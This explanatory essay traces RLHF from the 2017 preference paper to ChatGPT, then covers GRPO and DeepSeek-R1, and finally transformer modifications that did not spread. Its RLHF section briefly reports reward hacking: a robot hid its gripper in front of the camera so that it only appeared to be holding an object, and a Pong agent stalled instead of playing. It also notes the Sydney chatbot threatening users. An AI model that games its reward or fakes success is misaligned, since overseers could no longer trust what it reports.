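On 12 June 2017, the same day "Attention Is All You Need" appeared, a group from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's choices between short video clips. They tested it on simulated robots and old Atari games. In 2022 OpenAI used a later version to train ChatGPT. Most researchers now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

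Unlike the inventors of attention or diffusion, this group worked on AI safety and wanted AI systems to pursue the goals people actually have. Critics have since argued that the group mainly made AI more useful and so sped up its development.

### Turning choices into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody has a formula that measures how well an egg has been scrambled, and a program given a rough formula may maximise it and still produce inedible eggs.

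In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the reward formula with human comparisons. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment. Reinforcement learning then trains the program to maximise the predicted reward. These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour as it appears.

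If r_A and r_B are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is softmax with two items. If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the probability is 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings predict the winner of a chess game in the same way.

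The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.31, and if they pick B, it is 1.31. Training raises the reward of the chosen clip and lowers that of the other, and the effect is larger when the choice is surprising. Here, the effect is almost three times as large for B as for A. Because people make mistakes, the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers the predicted probability of A from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps any prediction at 0.95.

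### Robots and video games

The experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* hid the real reward from the program, so that it could learn its goal only from people.

| Task | Human judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Ranged from better than the real reward to failure |
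| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Succeeded |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | 1,300 | Succeeded much of the time |

The last three tasks had no ready-made reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that researchers spent two hours writing one for the backflip and got a clumsier flip than an hour of human feedback had produced. In ordinary Enduro, which rewards overtaking, people's judgements worked better than the score because they gave credit for getting close to the next car. In Qbert, where short clips are hard to judge, the program never got past the first level.

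Human judgement had become cheap enough to use in large-scale training. People had to watch only about 0.1 percent of the program's behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds per choice, so 5,000 choices cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The programs also learned to exploit the reward model and the people who trained it. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and hit the ball back and forth indefinitely. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

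### From clips to text

Christiano also tried the method on language in mid-2017, using an LSTM, but later said the results were not promising enough to pursue. Two years later OpenAI had GPT-2, a transformer that could already write fluently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version on people's choices among four pieces of text. From 5,000 choices, it learned to continue stories in a cheerful style, and raters preferred its text to the original model's 88 percent of the time.

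They subtracted a penalty from the reward to stop the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model happened to overrate:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the predicted reward for writing text y in response to x, π is the probability of y under the new model, and ρ is its probability under the original one. If training has made a text eight times as likely, the logarithm of π/ρ is 2.08, so the penalty is 0.21 when β is 0.1.

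The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied sentences from the source. The raters were told to penalise errors but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. They even preferred the copies to summaries written by people, although the researchers did not.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also describes a programming error that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The method trains a model towards whatever the reward favours, whether or not anyone intended it.

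A year later the team trained its raters more carefully and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference for the feedback models by only about five percentage points. The models also summarised news articles well without training on news.

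### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3 could do many tasks but often didn't do the one it was given. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote a list of other story ideas. It had learned to continue text from the internet, where one writing exercise often follows another.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3 in three steps to produce InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 requests, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

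Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had pretrained both models on about the same amount of text, so the compute-equivalent gain, measured by rater preference, was more than 100-fold. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took about 5×10^21 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

Retraining with RLHF lowered scores on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and in translation. A reviewer who relied on those benchmarks would have recorded a small decline, even though customers were getting a far more useful product. RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. Its effect was still broad, because InstructGPT also followed instructions about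 code and in other languages, both of which were rare in the new training data.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT the same way as InstructGPT, except with slightly different data, including conversations in which trainers played both the user and the AI. The underlying model had finished its main training early that year. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

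In 2026, learning from preferences is usually one of several stages in training a large language model. Developers use it mainly for qualities that can't be checked against a correct answer, such as tone and knowing when to refuse. For mathematics and programming, they rely more on training with checkable answers. Other AI models now make many of the comparisons. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

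### The dispute over speeding up AI

Christiano defended his work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in harder problems, such as how to supervise work that people can't evaluate. Some proposed solutions, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also depend on learning a reward from people. He thought someone had to get the simple version working first.

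As for speeding up AI, he argues that RLHF was not yet worth much commercially, because a model that imitates good answers is nearly as useful, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He guesses that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, replied that ChatGPT had just shown how valuable RLHF was. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon, because GPT-3 had been available for more than two years and the only other leading developer he could name with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees. DeepMind had used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow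 by September 2022, but that team included Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on language, so Sparrow isn't an independent case either.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was conversational and easy to use, and because most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on well-written dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

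The InstructGPT results offer a rough test of this. Raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and to a model trained only on the contractors' answers about 73 percent of the time. Under the preference formula, these figures correspond to reward differences of 1.7 and 1.0. Imitation alone accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.7, or two fifths of the improvement, which is substantial but too little to say that it does "nearly as well".

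Habryka's own test case was Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened users in February 2023. An outside commentator had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Others in the discussion replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly. None of them knew how it had been trained, so Sydney is weak evidence for either side.

Christiano and Habryka ended up closer to agreement than they began. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total he had first assumed was much smaller. He guessed that not releasing it would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

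Another critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal. This is true of the harm as well as the benefit. If his group brought RLHF forward by two years, it also brought forward the products, and the work was worthwhile only if those two years helped safety research more than they helped the race to build better AI. Christiano concedes that much of the follow-up research worked poorly with GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models, so researchers could have waited.

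Some critics doubt that RLHF had much safety benefit. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) disputes that it is a suitable method for AI safety. InstructGPT's record was mixed. When it had to answer from a given text, it made up information in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But when Ouyang and colleagues asked it for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because it was better at following instructions.

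### What a reader could have known in 2017

The 2017 paper discusses capability first and turns to the danger of misaligned goals in the next paragraph. Christiano and colleagues write that many tasks have goals that are hard to specify, and that overcoming this "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". This is a weak statement of generality because it names no new field, and they do not propose training language models. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) mentions natural language, but only as a way for people to give feedback.

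An outsider could still have inferred that the method would be useful for text, because the formula needs only two outputs that a person can compare. Researchers had also been using reinforcement learning to train translation and summarisation programs since 2015, with automatic scores such as BLEU as the reward, and a learned reward could replace those scores. The effect on general-purpose chatbots could not yet be seen, because it required language models that could already write well. Christiano's failed LSTM experiment suggests that even the method's inventor could not have demonstrated this effect that summer.

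The NIPS reviewers of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) were divided. The first expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community" and asked how well the reward model would work in other domains. The second called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones, and the third found it "rather incremental". Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons, though on much simpler problems. None of the reviewers mentioned language models or safety. The second and third reviewers' low opinion of the paper's novelty supports Christiano's view that someone else would have developed RLHF before long, but it poorly predicted the paper's importance.

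Even people interested in safety could overlook the paper. A blogger admits in a 2021 reading note, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, that they skipped the paper at first because human feedback looked like a step backwards from systems that teach themselves.

The evidence was much clearer by September 2019, when OpenAI wrote that reward learning for language was important "both from a capability and safety perspective". A year later, the summarisation results quantified the capability gain, with a small model beating one ten times its size. A reviewer who returned to the method then would have done so more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

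### Whether a safety paper would have been exempt

Both companies announced the 2017 method as safety research, and OpenAI called its post "representative of the work done by OpenAI's safety team". A reviewer looking for capability research would have missed the paper if they sorted by purpose or team name. They might have noticed it if they had read only the paper, since the NIPS reviewers treated it as ordinary reinforcement learning.

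Exempting papers based on their purpose is therefore unreliable, and it would also give researchers a reason to describe their work as safety research. It makes more sense to ask what each paper's method lets developers train that they couldn't before. Christiano and colleagues answered that question in their first paragraph, and a reviewer would have seen the answer if they had filled out a form on capability side effects.

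Even if someone had flagged the paper, it would still have been unclear what to do about it. The training that turned GPT-3 into a popular product also halved how often the model made things up, so a delay would have held back both the product and the improvement in accuracy.

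## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers: from mathematics to general reasoning

For some tasks, a computer can check the result without a human judge. For example, it can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, or whether a program passes its tests. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a language model writes many attempts at such a problem, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

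DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in a February 2024 paper about a small mathematics model. Eleven months later it released R1, a general-purpose model trained with GRPO that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics. Training on checkable answers is older than GRPO and works with other algorithms, so the two need separate grades.

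### Scoring attempts against each other

The usual algorithm for learning from human preferences was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It needs a second network, about as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in the text. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that score above the estimate. The second network uses a lot of memory, and it is hard to train because the reward usually comes only at the end of the text.

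Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed the second network. In their method, group relative policy optimization, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its "advantage", which sets how strongly training favours it.

Suppose a model tries four times to multiply 17 by 24 and answers 408, 398, 418 and 384. Only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the first attempt and lowers it for the others. If two of the four answers had been right, the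 advantages would have been 1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

Two safeguards keep the changes small. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. Training maximises

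min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" limits ρ to the given range. With ε at 0.2, the model gains nothing by making a successful token more than 20 percent likelier in one round. GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model, much as OpenAI did when it trained on human preferences.

### A small gain in a mathematics paper

Shao and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter programming model that solved 12.5 percent of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. Further training on 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages, raised this to 36.2 percent. Training on 776,000 worked examples then raised it to 46.8 percent. A final stage of training with GRPO, using about 144,000 questions and 64 attempts at each, raised it to 51.7 percent.

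GRPO added 4.9 points, about a fifth of what the extra text had added. It also raised scores on tests that hadn't supplied its training questions, such as a Chinese test, where the score rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent, but all of these tests were in mathematics.

In these experiments, a reward model trained on checks of answers scored each attempt, so the reward depended only indirectly on those checks. Scoring every step of the reasoning gave better results than scoring only the outcome.

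DeepSeekMath also tested why GRPO training worked. The training made the model's most common answer more reliable but did not increase the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. The paper concluded that GRPO made correct answers more frequent without improving the model's "fundamental capabilities".

### From STaR to R1

In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and three colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the answer and asked it to explain how to get there. They repeated the cycle with the improved model. The method needed a model that could already reason a little, and GPT-2 could not learn even arithmetic this way.

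In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the method. Two months later, *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, gave reinforcement learning with checkable answers its usual name, "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards". The institute used the technique as the final stage in training an open general-purpose model.

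*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger experiment. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on worked solutions. Simple programs set the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one, running code against tests, and checking that the model had marked where its reasoning began and ended. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because language models tend to exploit them in long training runs.

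The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high school students. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The training took about 101,000 GPU hours, which would cost $202,000 at rental prices. DeepSeek had reported about 2.8 million GPU hours for V3, so this training added less than 4 percent.

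R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, ordinary writing tasks and brief training on predicted preferences. The table compares both models with V3, DeepSeek's conventional chat model built on the same base. All scores are percentages.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
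| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers alone made R1-Zero excellent at problems with definite answers but poor at almost everything else a chatbot does. It scored lower at following format instructions than the base model had before this training (58.6 percent). R1's broad ability came from combining several kinds of training. DeepSeek also trained on programming, science and logic questions, so the gains in those subjects are not evidence that mathematics training transfers to them.

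V3-Base's training data included web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, which might have taught it to reason. To test this, DeepSeek applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the conventionally trained version, so the method does not depend on leaked reasoning from o1.

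R1's abilities were easy to copy. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples generated with R1's help scored 72.6 percent on AIME, while a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47.0 percent. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by the time *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the journal's reviewers, DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of R1 and added details about training data and safety. Those reviewers already knew that R1 had succeeded, so their reports are not evidence of whether experts would have foreseen it.

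### Does mathematics training help with other tasks?

Several groups have trained models on mathematics alone and tested them on other subjects, with conflicting results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training raised a model's average puzzle score from 9 to as much as 24 percent but made it worse at programming. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found steady gains on unfamiliar mathematics problems but only marginal gains in programming and science, and the larger models it tested got worse at logic puzzles.

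Part of the disagreement may come from how developers train their models. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that only some carried their mathematical gains over to other tasks. In its controlled experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning mostly kept or improved their other abilities, whereas models trained to imitate written solutions often lost some.

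How much a model gains from training on other subjects depends on the subject being tested, too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six kinds of task. Training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training on the same kind of task. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same in a 4-billion-parameter model. Training on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores barely changed with training on other subjects.

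A likely reason is that base models were trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so almost any training in reasoning helps them use that knowledge. If so, a higher mathematics score is weak evidence of better general reasoning, because mathematics is among the easiest subjects to improve. Some subjects also require different kinds of reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) measured how much the mix of reasoning steps that models use differs between subjects, where 0 means an identical mix. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and programming but 0.69 between programming and knowledge-heavy questions.

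*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes transfer as actively debated, though it argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled.

The technique could apply broadly even if models trained with it transfer poorly to other tasks. Researchers extended transformers from translation to image recognition by training new models on photographs, and developers can likewise extend reinforcement learning by writing checkers for new tasks. In the six-subject experiments, training on a simple mixture of all the tasks worked well, with little sign of interference between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers checkable rewards for code, science and computer networks as well as mathematics, and researchers have used GRPO to train a model that predicts citations. The main limit is whether someone can build a reliable checker for the task. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing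 as an example of a task where this is difficult.

### New ability or better aim

Researchers also disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

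Suppose a base model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. It will solve about 2 of them on the first try, but about 99 within 256 tries, because 1 − 0.98^256 is 0.994. A trained model might always solve 50 of the problems and never solve the other 50, however many tries it gets. The trained model is far more useful, even though the base model can solve more of the problems.

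Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models led on the first try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one widened the range of problems it could solve.

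One possible reason is that, under GRPO's formula, every advantage is zero when every attempt at a problem fails, so the model learns nothing from the problems that are beyond it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning that its base model lacked. This is plausible because improvements on each step multiply over a long problem. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate to 90 percent per step, it solves the whole problem about 12 percent of the time, even though none of the steps is new.

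Recent work has tried to identify more exactly what reinforcement learning changes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and an experiment by Wang and others in which starting an answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", recovered much of the gain from training. The paper's subtitle describes what reinforcement learning adds as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make".

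The evidence favours Yue and colleagues for the models they tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters. They left open whether much more training would change the result, so their findings are a poor guide to the largest runs of 2026.

If they are right, a safety evaluator can partly predict what training will bring out by giving the base model several hundred attempts at a dangerous task and checking each one. But this test would miss abilities like the one in the 20-step example.

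### Was GRPO the multiplier?

Yue and colleagues also trained the same model with six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO. For each, they measured how far the trained model's first-try score fell short of the base model's score with 256 tries. The shortfalls ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points, and GRPO's was the largest. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close once the researchers tuned one setting. GRPO needs less memory and tuning, which makes large experiments easier, but it isn't essential, since the Allen Institute used PPO for Tülu 3.

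The multiplier was training capable models on problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes its results to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes part of GRPO's success to its use on tasks with checkable answers.

A reviewer reading *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024 would more likely have flagged GRPO than the broader practice of using reinforcement learning to improve mathematics models, because GRPO was new, had a name and appeared in the abstract. The practice was already familiar from WizardMath and Math-Shepherd, which had used PPO without causing much alarm. The paper's experiments also favoured a learned reward model that scored each step. R1-Zero later succeeded with simple checks of the final answer, and DeepSeek listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

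### Foreseeability in February 2024

*DeepSeekMath* concludes that GRPO can improve mathematical reasoning while using less memory. Its conclusion makes no claim about other subjects, but readers could have inferred that GRPO would work more generally, because it needs only a score for each attempt and people were already using PPO to train chatbots.

Early reactions fit this grade. In May 2024 DeepSeek used GRPO to train V2, its general chat model, and by September Alibaba had used it for its Qwen mathematics models. But the Allen Institute still chose PPO in November. Specialists seem to have treated GRPO as a useful way to save computing resources, as the paper had presented it.

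In 2022, the conclusion of *STaR* called learning to reason from examples without written reasoning "a very general approach". The size of the gain was not yet visible because it depended on better base models. Even in DeepSeek's early work on R1, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and only models with at least 32 billion improved substantially. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did improve, but it was already specialised in mathematics. A reviewer who tried the method on an ordinary small model could easily have dismissed it.

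GRPO took 11 months to go from its first paper to a leading general-purpose model, R1. Diffusion took about seven years to reach widely used image generators, and learning from human preferences took more than five to reach ChatGPT. Counting from *STaR*, R1 took nearly three years, about as long as transformers took to match convolutional networks on photographs. The step from GRPO to R1 was fast because several companies already had strong base models and the method needed no new kind of hardware. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a similar reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same month as R1, so withholding GRPO would have achieved little.

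The release of o1 was the clearest signal to look again. A reviewer who then searched for published ways to train on checkable answers would have found both *STaR* and GRPO, but would have had only four months before R1 appeared. By comparison, 26 months passed between the breakthrough in diffusion and the release of Stable Diffusion.

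## Promising techniques that did not spread

The six techniques described so far all succeeded, so any feature they share might be just as common among techniques that failed. Two research groups retested published changes to the transformer under equal conditions and found that most brought no clear gain. Capsule networks and neural ordinary differential equations became famous but did not spread widely. Generative adversarial networks did spread, but diffusion models later replaced them in most of their main uses.

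### Forty changes to the transformer

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, yet most widely used models still followed the original design closely. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 of the changes in a single Google codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They added each change to a transformer with 223 million parameters, kept the training settings fixed, and tested the result on translation, summarising, question answering and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

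Most changes didn't help. Several that did were small, such as RMSNorm and a new activation function called SwiGLU. An activation function is a fixed curve that a network applies to the numbers inside it. SwiGLU computes two sets of numbers from the same input and multiplies them in pairs, so one set controls how much of the other gets through. It raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 76.0 without noticeably slowing training.

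Other changes worked but had drawbacks. Mixtures of experts needed three to five times as many parameters, although they used only some of them at each step. A few of the successful changes had been developed in the same Google codebase that the study used, which may have favored them. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the study, had proposed SwiGLU and helped develop both mixtures of experts and the codebase. But other companies have since adopted SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixtures of experts in their own large language models, so those gains were probably real. The retest predicted fairly well which changes would spread, and it needed only a small network.

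Transparent attention, which researchers developed for translation, shows why testing on only one task is risky. In the retest, it raised the translation score slightly, from 26.62 to 26.80 BLEU, but lowered the SuperGLUE score to 54.3.

Narang and colleagues checked whether faulty implementations or bad settings might explain why some techniques failed. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the reimplementation was correct. They also tried 25 settings for one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. The best reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

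### Nineteen newer changes

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter networks on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order, and judged them by their average accuracy on 12 benchmarks of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

Identical networks that start from different random parameters end up with slightly different scores, so a small gain may be luck. To measure this noise, the team trained the unmodified network three times and got 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent. The mean is 48.29 and the standard deviation is 0.208. They then converted each modified network's score x into

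z = (x − 48.29) / 0.208

and treated anything between −2 and 2 as noise. A change called Softpick scored 49.22, so its z was about 4.5.

With 19 independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62 percent. The team therefore divided the threshold by 19 (the Bonferroni correction). Before the correction, six changes looked better than the baseline, six looked worse and seven showed no clear difference. Afterward, only Softpick and HybridNorm still counted as improvements.

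| Change | Loss, 1.2 billion | Score (%), 1.2 billion | Score (%), 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| HybridNorm | not given | 49.0 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| None (baseline) | 2.489 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
| Attention Residuals | 2.817 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2 | 31.9 |

The team's version of Softpick subtracts 1/n from each of the n attention weights and sets negative results to zero. The weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the earlier translation example would become 0.34, 0 and 0. HybridNorm moves some normalization steps from before a block to after it. At 3 billion parameters, training with it collapsed in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Therefore, only one of the 19 changes passed both tests.

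Even that count may be too high, because the calculation treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as if it were exact. A t-test, which allows for this uncertainty, would give HybridNorm's result a p-value of roughly 0.1, which misses even the ordinary threshold. Softpick also had three runs, and its t-test gave a p-value of 0.005, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

A strict threshold also rejects real gains. The team retrained seven promising changes at 3 billion parameters, including six that had failed the correction or had never left the noise band, and two combinations did especially well. All seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Because they share a single baseline run, an unlucky baseline would inflate all seven gains, but the consistent improvement still suggests that some of the rejected changes help a little. Softpick fell from first place among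 the seven to sixth.

The loss was a poor guide to some of the failures. Sigmoid attention, which scores each word separately instead of making the weights add up to 1, had a loss 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. SSMax, which rescales the scores before softmax, had a loss 3.0 percent above the baseline's, but its accuracy was only 6 points lower. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, the baseline scored 42 percent and sigmoid attention scored almost zero, perhaps because its attention was too spread out to pick one word. That gap accounts for only 3.5 of the 16 points, and the drops Zhao and colleagues report on the other tasks are too small to explain the rest, so the cause remains uncertain.

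The loss ranked both failures as worse than the baseline, but it was less useful for finding successes. Softpick and QK-Norm improved it by 0.3 and 0.5 percent, less than the 0.6 percent difference between training the same unmodified network on two kinds of chip. A reviewer should therefore be wary of small compute-equivalent gains calculated from loss alone.

The study has important limits. Its 19 changes were chosen to cover several categories, not at random, and it tested only one version of each, without tuning its settings. The version of Hyper-Connections it tested left out much of the mixing between parallel totals, so that version's failure is weak evidence against the full method. SSMax was meant for long texts, but the training texts had only 1,024 tokens.

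GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, clearly beat a baseline with an older activation function in the 2021 study, but in the 2026 study it only matched a baseline that already used SwiGLU. A retest measures what a technique adds to current practice, so a good technique can fail because a similar one is already standard.

### Capsule networks

Geoffrey Hinton believed that convolutional networks had a basic flaw. They struggle to recognise an object from a new angle unless they have seen many examples. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) proposed an alternative built from capsules, small groups of units that each represent one object or part. A capsule outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that the object or part is present and whose direction describes properties such as position and tilt.

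Each capsule predicts the output of the larger objects it might belong to. If a nose capsule and a mouth capsule predict a face in the same position, the face capsule becomes active. For a larger object j,

s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_ij  and  v_j = (‖s_j‖² / (1 + ‖s_j‖²)) × s_j / ‖s_j‖

where û_ij is part i's prediction, c_ij is the share of its output that it sends to j, and v_j is the result. The second formula keeps the length below 1, turning a length of 3 into 0.9 and a length of 0.1 into about 0.01. The shares start out equal. After each round, the network takes the dot product of each prediction and the result, adds it to a running score, and recalculates the shares with softmax. If a part has two possible parents and the dot products are 0.8 and −0.2, its shares change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.73 and 0.27.

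The capsule network had an error rate of 0.25 percent on handwritten digits, compared with 0.39 percent for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. Its error rate on pairs of overlapping digits was 5.2 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for the convolutional network. On slightly distorted digits, a similar capsule network got 79 percent right and a similar convolutional network got 66 percent.

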